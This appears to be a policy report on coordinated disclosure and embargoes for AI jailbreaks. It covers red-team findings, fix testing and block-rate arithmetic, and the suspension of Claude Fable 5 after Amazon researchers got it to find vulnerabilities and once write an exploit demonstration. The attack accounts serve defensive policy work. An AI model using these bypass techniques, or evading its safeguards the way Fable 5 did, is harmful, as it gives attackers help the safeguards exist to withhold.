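The Forum has understandable reasons to be wary of some of these developers. Meserole told Congress that distilled models are especially dangerous when a developer releases them openly, because anyone can then use their abilities without safeguards. A developer accused of copying the members' models could also use jailbreaks the members shared to attack those models. And warning the developer of an open-weight model would do less good, because it can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

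The developer of an open-weight model could improve the next version and publish advice for companies that run the current one. A hospital that uses the model behind its own safety classifier could update that classifier if it knew of a new jailbreak. The Forum could send downstream developers like this a description of the weakness without the working prompts, much as Linux maintainers now disclose a bug without the code that triggers it.

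People also disagree about whether to expand the Forum's agreement or replace it. *AI Integrity* calls for an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), the kind of body that banking and other industries use to exchange security warnings. The centre would include xAI, large cloud companies and US security agencies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also favours a dedicated body, and stresses that companies will keep taking part only if it has clear rules and is useful to them.

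Meserole argued instead for strengthening existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. He has an obvious interest in that answer, but companies' incentives partly support his argument. Companies are less likely to admit failures to 20 organisations, some of which can investigate them, than to five competitors with similar failures. A larger body might therefore reach more developers but hear about fewer jailbreaks.

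In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to test sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on this and also exploring how to share information with governments. As of 10 September, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no further update on the agreement. A trial may have begun without an announcement, but the Forum hadn't publicly named any company outside the original six as a participant.

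## What counts as a fix for an AI model

Forum members can't compare how quickly they fix jailbreaks unless they agree on when a jailbreak is fixed. Any embargo that lasts "until fixed" requires the same agreement. In the clinic case, the researcher could send the malformed request again and see that the patched program no longer returned another clinic's appointments. One such test proves little for an AI model, because its answers vary between tries and a reworded version of the jailbreak may still work.

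### Patches and safeguards

A software patch corrects an error that engineers can locate in the code, though it may miss part of the problem, as the first patch did in the clinic case. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) describes official patches that failed to block the exploit they targeted. One patch for a 2023 vulnerability in Apache InLong, a data-transfer program, left a related function exposed until June 2026. But the maintainers could then find the remaining faulty code and correct it.

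Nobody can identify faulty lines of code in a jailbroken model, because its behaviour comes from billions of parameters acting together. Its developer can retrain it to refuse the jailbreak, but this takes time and may change other behaviour. Updating a safety classifier is usually quicker because the model itself stays the same.

The developer can also restrict access, for example by checking users' identities or withdrawing the model. It can also watch for misuse and ban the accounts responsible. A ban comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer, but it limits how often an attacker can try. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends stronger and faster responses to more dangerous jailbreaks.

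Some flaws in AI products are in the ordinary code around the model, where engineers can still locate and patch an error. These patches may be larger than usual. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that fixes changed a median of 43 lines in programs that rely on a model while they run, compared with 14 in other AI-related software.

### Why hosted models suit short embargoes

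Hosted models have almost no patch gap, unlike phones. According to *Aftershock* (2026), Linux fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach the monthly versions of Android's kernel and 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, although the Pixel figure comes from only eight cases. Publishing a flaw when the Linux fix appears therefore exposes phone users for months, while publishing after a hosted model is fixed exposes hardly anyone, unless the flaw also affects other companies' models.

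In July 2025, OpenAI worked with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, to look for flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and other software for its user. CAISI found two vulnerabilities. At first, it thought the product's other protections would prevent attackers from exploiting them. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

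CAISI reported the flaws immediately and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Even if somebody else had a 50% chance of finding a flaw within a month, they would have only about a 2% chance of finding it in one day.

The case is better evidence about how fast a developer can deploy a fix than about jailbreaks. CAISI had found conventional software vulnerabilities, so OpenAI's engineers had errors to locate. CAISI also had an established partnership with OpenAI, which most finders lack. But OpenAI also responded fairly quickly to an outside security firm, Zenity. SecurityWeek reports that Zenity told OpenAI about another agent flaw on 4 June and that OpenAI fixed it on 8 June.

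Other hosted services have taken much longer. Starting in June 2025, researchers told 28 AI providers about Whisper Leak, a way to infer what a user is discussing with a chatbot from the pattern of encrypted traffic. OpenAI and xAI fixed it in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to fix it, and others never responded, according to *Whisper Leak* (2025). The researchers published in November. Publishing in August, once OpenAI and xAI had fixed the flaw, would have exposed Microsoft's users, so even hosted models may need a longer embargo when a flaw affects many developers.

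Users of a hosted model may also rely on software that the model's developer doesn't run. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in programs that connect AI assistants to other systems. Fixes existed for the five that the firm had made public, but many of the others had no fix yet. Updating the model doesn't fix these programs, which need ordinary patches.

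### Repairs after government tests

It is harder to say when a jailbreak was fixed. In May 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened its defences, and AISI tested them again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's code, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. VentureBeat reports that the findings on ChatGPT Agent included seven universal exploits and that OpenAI deployed fixes before launch.

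By the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but only by using sophisticated techniques and setting off many warnings in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI expects these warnings would eventually get a real attacker banned. The testers had an easier task than an attacker would, because OpenAI had switched off bans for them and given them details of its safeguards. The repairs made jailbreaks harder to carry out and easier to detect, but an embargo set to last until AISI could find none would not have ended.

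CAISI and AISI tested successive versions of Anthropic's safety classifiers before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company patched some weaknesses individually. One universal jailbreak revealed a broader weakness, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that jailbreak.

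The government testers also built an automated system that improved a weaker jailbreak until it became an effective universal one. A partial fix may therefore leave attackers with a weaker jailbreak that they can improve in the same way.

These accounts come from the companies whose products were at fault, and neither includes how long any jailbreak repair took. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies gave AISI in-depth access, but adds no measurements.

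### Block rates, retries and false alarms

A safety classifier learns from examples to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Better examples make it more accurate, but CNAS explains that no model does this perfectly, so some jailbreaks will always get through. Fixing a jailbreak therefore means making it work less often.

Suppose an updated classifier blocks a share *b* of attempts to use a reported jailbreak. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

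1 − *b*^*n*

The table gives the result for three invented block rates.

| Block rate | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Blocking 99% of attacks may not be enough to count as a fix, because an attacker with 100 tries would probably get through. If the developer bans each account after ten blocked tries, the attacker has only about a 10% chance of getting through with each account. Monitoring can therefore be part of the fix, as long as attackers can't easily open new accounts.

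The tries are unlikely to be fully independent. A classifier that blocks a prompt once may block the same prompt every time, so repeating it would be useless and the table would overstate the danger. An attacker who rewords the prompt after each refusal may learn what gets through, in which case the table understates the danger.

Raising the block rate usually means refusing more harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 100 jailbreak attempts and 10 million harmless requests a day. If its classifier is set to block 99% of jailbreak attempts, it misses one a day and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, or 10,000 a day. If it is set to block 99.9%, it misses one every ten days but wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests, or 50,000 a day. Over ten days, the stricter setting stops about nine more jailbreak attempts and refuses 400,000 more harmless requests.

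Blocking some harmless requests might be reasonable if a successful jailbreak could help someone make a chemical weapon, but not if it only produces insults. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5's safeguards cautious, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests. In cybersecurity, harmful and harmless requests can be nearly identical. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes an argument that Anthropic couldn't block the disputed requests without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

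### Blocking a class from a few examples

Google excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme on the grounds that fixing them takes long-term work. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a much quicker repair on GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models.

"Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples" describes a test in which researchers gave a defence one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak. A language model wrote 1,000 similar prompts for each type, and the researchers used them to retrain a classifier that checks requests before they reach the protected model. New jailbreaks of the same types then succeeded 99.6% less often, and altered versions succeeded 93.6% less often. The classifier refused slightly more harmless requests than before.

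When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with 1.3% when they used all the extra generated prompts. A finder who supplies one clear example may therefore give a developer enough to start with.

A persistent attacker could still succeed after these reductions. If a jailbreak had worked half the time, it would now work 0.2% of the time, and an altered version would work 3.2% of the time. Over 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success would be 18% for the original type and 96% for the altered version.

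Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may not be enough when a single answer can do serious harm. It also works only if the developer notices the jailbreak, and attackers who know how the defence works may find ways around it. The experiment used 2024 models and did not measure how long a company would take to test and release the new classifier.

More recent evidence partly supports each side. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness it found in four leading models belonged to a known class with an existing defence, but that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. Strong safeguards can also fail when attackers improve. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a defence for which 1,700 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. AISI developed a stronger attack method in February, and in April it found a universal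 jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

An embargo on one reported jailbreak only has to last until the quick repair is done, not until the long-term work that Google describes is finished. It has to last longer if blocking the reported prompts would leave the underlying weakness open, as with the jailbreak that led Anthropic to rebuild its safeguards.

### A test for "fixed"

The finder and the developer could agree on a test for the fix when the embargo begins. The test should include variants of the reported attack that the developer hasn't seen, because otherwise the developer could pass by blocking only the exact text in the report. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, since a classifier that blocks everything would stop every jailbreak.

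The number of tries needed to test a fix depends on how rarely the jailbreak must work for the fix to count. If 300 independent tries all fail, the tester can be about 95% confident that the jailbreak works less than 1% of the time. Showing that it works less than 0.1% of the time, at the same confidence, takes about 3,000 failed tries.

Both sides also need to agree on what counts as a successful attack. *JailMeter* (2026) points out that a model may seem willing to help and then give nothing that meets the request. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that runs AI tests, notes that studies use different thresholds for success, which can produce very different success rates. Its researchers couldn't always reproduce others' published rates.

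If the threshold for a fix is badly chosen, a trivial repair could count as one. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. A developer that reduced a jailbreak's success rate from 80% to 70% could say it was no longer universal, although it would be almost as dangerous as before.

FAR.AI's other measure, the cost of finding a working jailbreak, is harder to game because it accounts for retries and variants. The estimates ranged from $58, for a jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject tested, to more than $14,000 for the two strongest models. These figures assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools, and an expert could probably find a jailbreak for less.

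Developers should repeat the tests for old jailbreaks before each release, as software companies do for old bugs, because a fix in one model may not carry over to the next. JailMeter tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that newer models generally resisted them better. But *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found the opposite for the newest Claude model it tested. Attacks succeeded 8.19% of the time on Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% on Fable 5 and 5.76% on Opus 4.8.

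### How long reported jailbreaks keep working

Good data exist on how long software vendors take to fix vulnerabilities. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, publishes the date of each report and each release. *SoK* (2026) sampled 1,417 of the initiative's advisories and found that the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. For outside reports about Chrome, the median in 2026 was between 36 and 45 days.

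No comparable figures appear to exist for jailbreaks, which is partly why Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house to publish each model's time to fix. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker whose team had worked on fixes with OpenAI and Anthropic said outsiders find it hard to follow what is happening.

Some jailbreaks appear to last a long time. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that a universal jailbreak still worked on many leading models more than seven months after it became public. Futurism reports that they warned the developers, but some didn't reply and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes. People tend to publicise jailbreaks that survive, so cases like this can't show how long a typical one lasts.

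The record for a jailbreak called Inception is less clear. CERT/CC told most of the affected companies about it on 6 March 2025 and published its note 50 days later. X, listed for Grok, had only 17 days' notice. According to the note, various companies had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. Yet it includes a company statement only from DeepSeek, and it lists the status of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as "unknown".

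The researcher whose complaint iGuRu.gr relayed says Inception still worked on Claude when he retested it a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026. If he is right, and this is the jailbreak in CERT/CC's note, it worked about 19 months after CERT/CC published the note. His test can't show whether Anthropic never blocked the jailbreak or blocked it but lost the protection in a later model.

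Developers could settle such questions by retesting each reported jailbreak after 7, 30 and 90 days and publishing the share that still work, without revealing any prompts. This seems feasible, since OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company already uses automated attacks to find and patch flaws in its Atlas browser.

### Open-weight models

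None of these repairs reaches copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An attacker can run a downloaded copy without a safety classifier and retrain it to stop refusing. An attacker who can do this hardly needs a jailbreak, so keeping jailbreaks secret offers little protection.

A newly released open-weight model may not be much safer. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reports that when DeepSeek released its open R1 model, experts noticed it was vulnerable to jailbreaks that other developers had patched long before. DeepSeek told CERT/CC in March 2025 that it would keep improving its model's protection, but the improvements can only help people who use the improved version.

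The earlier rule for ending an embargo depended on the harm stopping once users have the fix. That never happens with downloaded copies of a model, so an embargo "until fixed" would never end. Waiting is useful only if other defences improve in the meantime, such as a classifier used by a hospital that runs the model. If the jailbreak gets the model to help with cyberattacks, the owners of likely targets could strengthen their security, which CNAS recommends as a broader response to dangerous jailbreaks.

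The finder should therefore first tell the people who can build those defences, then set a disclosure date based on how long they need. If the jailbreak also works on hosted models, their developers need time to block it too. Once they have blocked it, further secrecy mostly keeps the hospital and others who run the open model from learning that they need protection.

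## Grading a jailbreak: the Fable 5 case

How quickly a developer should repair a jailbreak and how long any embargo should last depend on how dangerous the jailbreak is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the danger of one jailbreak, and the public lost access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks. Publishing a jailbreak can raise its grade on this scale, which is awkward for embargoes.

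### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

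Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. According to Luta Security, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted some. Luta is run by Katie Moussouris, who announced Microsoft's switch to coordinated disclosure in 2010. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, which meant finding the vulnerabilities first. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

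Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, dealt with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that President Trump approved their decision.

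On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive placing them under export controls, which barred access by all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m.

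### Whether there was an embargo

Accounts differ on who started the conversation between Amazon and the government. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. This fits the public statement of an Amazon spokesperson, who said that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

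None of these accounts mentions an embargo or a disclosure deadline. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it first contacted Anthropic, so Anthropic may have had two days to respond before officials heard of the jailbreak, or no time at all. Anthropic obtained Amazon's report and gave it to Moussouris to review. Participants in an ordinary embargo would have agreed beforehand to share the report this way, but nobody has said whether Amazon agreed to it.

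It is also unclear how many people had found the jailbreak. CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Axios reported only that other companies had called the government, and Anthropic understood that officials had received a single jailbreak. If several teams found the same jailbreak within three days of release, a long embargo would not have protected anyone.

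Moussouris described the technique publicly within days, well before Anthropic announced a fix. This would normally have put users at risk, but the model was offline, so attackers couldn't try the technique on it. A developer of a hosted model can always take it offline to gain time for a repair, but this is very disruptive. Fable 5's suspension cut off everyone using the model for legitimate work, including people who defend software against attackers.

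### Two accounts of the danger

The same night, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which describes a narrow jailbreak used to find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and that if the government recalled every developer's models over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop.

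Anthropic later added test results showing that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All the models it tried, at least eight including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

The government's side is harder to assess because officials made most of their case anonymously. Anthropic said the directive didn't explain the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The administration described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner". One official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were below Mythos's level. Another person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the controls by fixing the jailbreak or pausing access, but had been "overly confident".

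There is a reasonable argument behind these remarks. Somebody had got past a safeguard on an unusually capable model, and after three days nobody could be sure how much further the same technique would go. Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Tests on harder targets would be the best evidence for that, but Anthropic's published comparison with weaker models covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A determined attacker with more time might have obtained more than Amazon's researchers did.

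Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in calling the jailbreak minor, and it ran the comparison itself. Its first statement did not mention the exploit demonstration. In July, Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity uses that puts exploit development among the high-risk activities Fable 5 should block. The demonstration may have been harmless, since much weaker models could write it too, but the safeguard still let through a kind of output that Anthropic meant it to stop.

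Moussouris largely agreed with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. She is an experienced outsider, though Anthropic chose her. About 100 security professionals also signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls, arguing that Mythos-class models were very good at finding flaws but not uniquely so.

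The letter is good evidence of what many practitioners thought of the policy, but weaker evidence about Amazon's finding. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so most signatories were presumably judging from press accounts and their experience with other models.

The choice of reviewer was also disputed. Kahn reports that a source told Axios the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that hiring her may have helped bring on the controls. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on a reviewer before the release, they could have argued about the evidence rather than the reviewer.

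### What the new classifier changed

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic had agreed with the Commerce Department to release the models with new safeguards against jailbreaks.

The main addition was a safety classifier Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies blocking them.

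Moussouris had written that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure measures only how often the classifier stops one technique, so it doesn't contradict her. A model still can't repair insecure code without finding what is wrong with it, and the extra false alarms make the model less useful to defenders, as she predicted.

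When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration, so an attacker who repeated Amazon's experiment might still get the result from the weaker model. This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to keep people from using capabilities that only Fable 5 has, but it adds little protection against the outputs that alarmed the government.

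Researchers at CAISI, the government body that had tested ChatGPT Agent, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats this as independent confirmation of the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement says only that CAISI shared this general opinion. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its opinion also counts against the decision to suspend the model.

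### The proposed severity scale

The dispute was about severity because jailbreaks were expected. According to CNAS, before the release the UK's AISI had developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. In the same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Developers therefore need a way to decide which jailbreaks to treat as emergencies.

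The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Anthropic pointed out that jailbreaks had no equivalent, so governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July.

The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has five bands, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on four scores.

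| Score | Low if | High if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output greatly speeds up experts' work |
| Breadth | The technique works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

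Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak might require expert prompting but produce an attack that would impress a professional hacker. Such a jailbreak would score low on ease of weaponization and high on capability gain.

If *C*, *B*, *W* and *D* stand for the four scores in the table's order, the total is

*S* = *C* + *B* + *W* + *D*

and a higher total puts the jailbreak in a higher band. There is one exception. If *C* is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

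Reviewers may raise the band that this sum gives, but they may not lower it. They may raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another open finding makes it worse. This rule stops a developer from arguing the grade down after adding up the scores, but not from choosing a low score for capability gain at the start.

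*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0, because anyone can already read the tutorials.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak also scores zero for capability gain and so belongs in the lowest band. Anthropic was therefore proposing a rule that would classify the jailbreak as merely informational, just after the government had withdrawn its product because of it. The rule is still sensible, since an attacker gains nothing from a jailbreak that produces what a free tool already offers. But the grade then depends almost entirely on the comparison with other models, so someone other than the developer should check it.

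### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that an Alibaba engineer reported in 2021. The table shows how the draft's rules apply at two dates to a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw.

| | December 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High, because no other tool can find the flaw | Zero, because every scanner detects it |
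| Breadth | Zero if the technique finds only this flaw | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | Depends on the skill and retries needed | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Depends on who knows the technique | Not scored |
| Grade | Based on the total, and reviewers may raise it | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing on both dates, but the grade falls because attackers have since gained other ways to find the flaw and defenders have learned to look for it. The 2021 case also shows why reviewers need the power to raise a grade. A technique that finds a single flaw gets no points for breadth, but Log4Shell was in so much software that it was enough to cause a disaster by itself.

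If a jailbreak's grade depends on what else is available to attackers, it can fall even as the world becomes more dangerous. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Attackers can now get help from that model, so a jailbreak of the well-protected one offers them less that is new, and the jailbreak's grade drops.

This is a particular problem for jailbreaks that work on several models. A researcher with a jailbreak for five companies' models could report it to all of them, and each company could reply that attackers can get the same help from the other four. If jailbroken competitors count as existing tools, all five could score the jailbreak zero. Reviewers could avoid this by comparing the result only with what attackers can get without using the same jailbreak on another model.

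### How publication raises the grade

The discoverability score (*D*) matters most for embargoes. If a trusted researcher spends months finding a jailbreak and reports it confidentially, *D* is zero. If she then publishes the technique, *D* rises to its maximum while the other three scores stay the same. The total rises by the same amount as *D*, which may move the jailbreak into a higher band. Publication leaves the total unchanged only if capability gain is zero, because scoring has already stopped.

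This is reasonable for a developer deciding what to fix first. More attackers can use a public jailbreak than a secret one, and Google's 7-day deadline for vulnerabilities under attack follows similar logic. But the grade also affects how people behave during an embargo. Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how strongly to respond, so a finder who keeps quiet may get a slower repair than one who posts the jailbreak on social media. A finder who thinks a developer is neglecting her report could raise its priority by publishing the jailbreak.

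The developer, by contrast, can argue that the finder made the jailbreak more dangerous if it was CJS-2 in private and becomes CJS-3 on the day of publication. That is true in the short term, but it leaves out how long the developer had to fix the jailbreak beforehand. The developer could also use this argument to justify NDAs with no end date, because a jailbreak that stays secret keeps its lower grade.

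A score of zero also ignores rediscovery, which a trusted reporter can't prevent by keeping her word.

The draft is ambiguous about how to score techniques that are easy to find but not yet public. Amazon's jailbreak was simple, so it might deserve the top score for discoverability. But if Amazon had reported it to Anthropic in confidence and told nobody else, it would have scored zero under the rule for trusted reporters. The top score is better for deciding an embargo, because other people are likely to think of an easy technique too.

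Developers could solve much of this by giving each jailbreak two grades when the report arrives, one for its current severity and one for its severity once public. They would use the first to decide whether to wake engineers at night and the second to decide how much work to put into the repair before the embargo ends. A developer that knew a CJS-2 jailbreak would become CJS-3 on publication could plan for CJS-3 from the start.

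The two grades would also help if developers ever set embargoes by severity, as Anthropic does for software vulnerabilities despite Silvanovich's objections. With only the present grade, a jailbreak reported confidentially would look less severe and might get a longer embargo, even if other people could easily find it.

CNAS proposes a scale that makes finer distinctions about publication. Its four criteria are how many subjects the jailbreak works on, whether it also works in long conversations and agents' tasks, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain it. The last criterion separates publishing a technique from publishing a working prompt. A finder could therefore explain what kind of safeguard failed but withhold the prompt, which would raise the grade less than full publication would.

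### Who does the grading

Resilient Cyber, a newsletter on security practice, supports a common scale but warns against relying on it alone. CVSS measures how severe a vulnerability could be in theory, but does not account for whether attackers are using it or what the affected computer does. For years, the US government used CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for its own agencies, then replaced them with a method that considers such factors.

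Anthropic's draft has a similar gap. A jailbreak that works on a customer service chatbot is much less worrying than the same jailbreak on an agent with access to a company's servers. The developer can grade the technique, but only the company that deploys the agent knows what the agent can access. Resilient Cyber doubts that most companies would do the extra work of assessing that access, since most never did the equivalent for CVSS.

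The newsletter's other objection is that the companies drafting the scale also make the models it grades. It recommends that OWASP, a non-profit already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, do the work instead. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so the recommendation isn't neutral, but the concern about self-grading is fair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had complained that developers dispute the severity of reports about their own models, and a published scale at least lets a finder say which score she disagrees with.

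Ferreira reported that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own CVSS-style system, which grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four. A grade based on them alone would not rise just because someone had published the jailbreak. The proposal has a better chance of becoming a common standard than one company's draft, although the Forum's members would still be grading themselves.

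A government body could check the grades instead. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. The two agencies would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry, judge its severity and authorise public disclosure. Had this process existed in June, officials would have had their own test results instead of having to choose between Amazon's account and Anthropic's. But a finder who needs the agencies' permission to publish can no longer set a deadline, and the NSA, as an intelligence agency, may have its own reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret.

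### Early notice to the government

Anthropic made several promises to the government when the controls ended. It will give federal testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so they can look for weaknesses before release. It will also quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the new safeguards for testing, and send officials its threat reports before publication. Fortune (2026) interpreted the early access as an attempt to avoid another interruption like the one in June.

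In these promises, Anthropic did not say what counts as significant or how many hours "quickly" means, so early notice is hard to predict. By contrast, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers 24 hours to warn of an exploited vulnerability. Anthropic could use the severity scale to set a threshold, for instance by promising to report every jailbreak of CJS-3 or above within a day.

Notifying the government also adds people to the embargo, and officials can use the information for more than helping with a repair. In June they withdrew the product about a day after Amazon's call. A company that expects this may hesitate to report its own jailbreaks, which is the Forum's usual objection to linking voluntary sharing with penalties. But a company that stays silent risks a competitor or investor making the call first. Agreed grades would help if officials also said which responses each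 grade could lead to, so that a company reporting a CJS-1 jailbreak would know it wasn't risking a shutdown.

Anthropic also promised to take part in a government clearing house for cybersecurity vulnerabilities established by an executive order of 2 June 2026. This is apparently Gold Eagle. Moussouris says its job is to coordinate scans, check findings and prioritize repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure, so it doesn't seem to be a place to report jailbreaks.

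Amazon didn't need such a place, because its chief executive could speak to the Treasury Secretary. An independent researcher with a more dangerous jailbreak could submit it to Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, but if Anthropic graded it CJS-0, she would have no comparable way to get a second opinion from the government.

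## Which AI safety findings suit an embargo

The Fable 5 dispute was about a jailbreak of one company's hosted model. This kind of AI finding is the most like a software vulnerability, because the developer can block the jailbreak for every user at once. An embargo may protect nobody when researchers find a flaw that many companies' models share, a new ability that would be dangerous if misused, or a training method that makes models misaligned, meaning that the models pursue aims their developers didn't intend.

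### Five conditions

An embargo helps only if somebody can fix the flaw and is likely to finish before the embargo ends. Attackers must also be unlikely to find the flaw in the meantime, and everyone told about it must be able to keep the secret. Somebody has to publish the finding afterwards, or it will stay secret.

The table applies these conditions to five kinds of finding.

| Finding | Who can fix it? | How soon? | Could attackers find it first? | Can those told keep it secret? | Who publishes? |
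|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of one hosted model | Its developer | Days or weeks for a quick block | Yes, if it is simple | Usually, since only one company needs to know | The finder, unless an NDA forbids it |
| Flaw shared by many models | Each developer separately | When the slowest has finished | More likely, since any of the models can reveal it | Less likely with each company told | The finder or a coordinator, on a common date |
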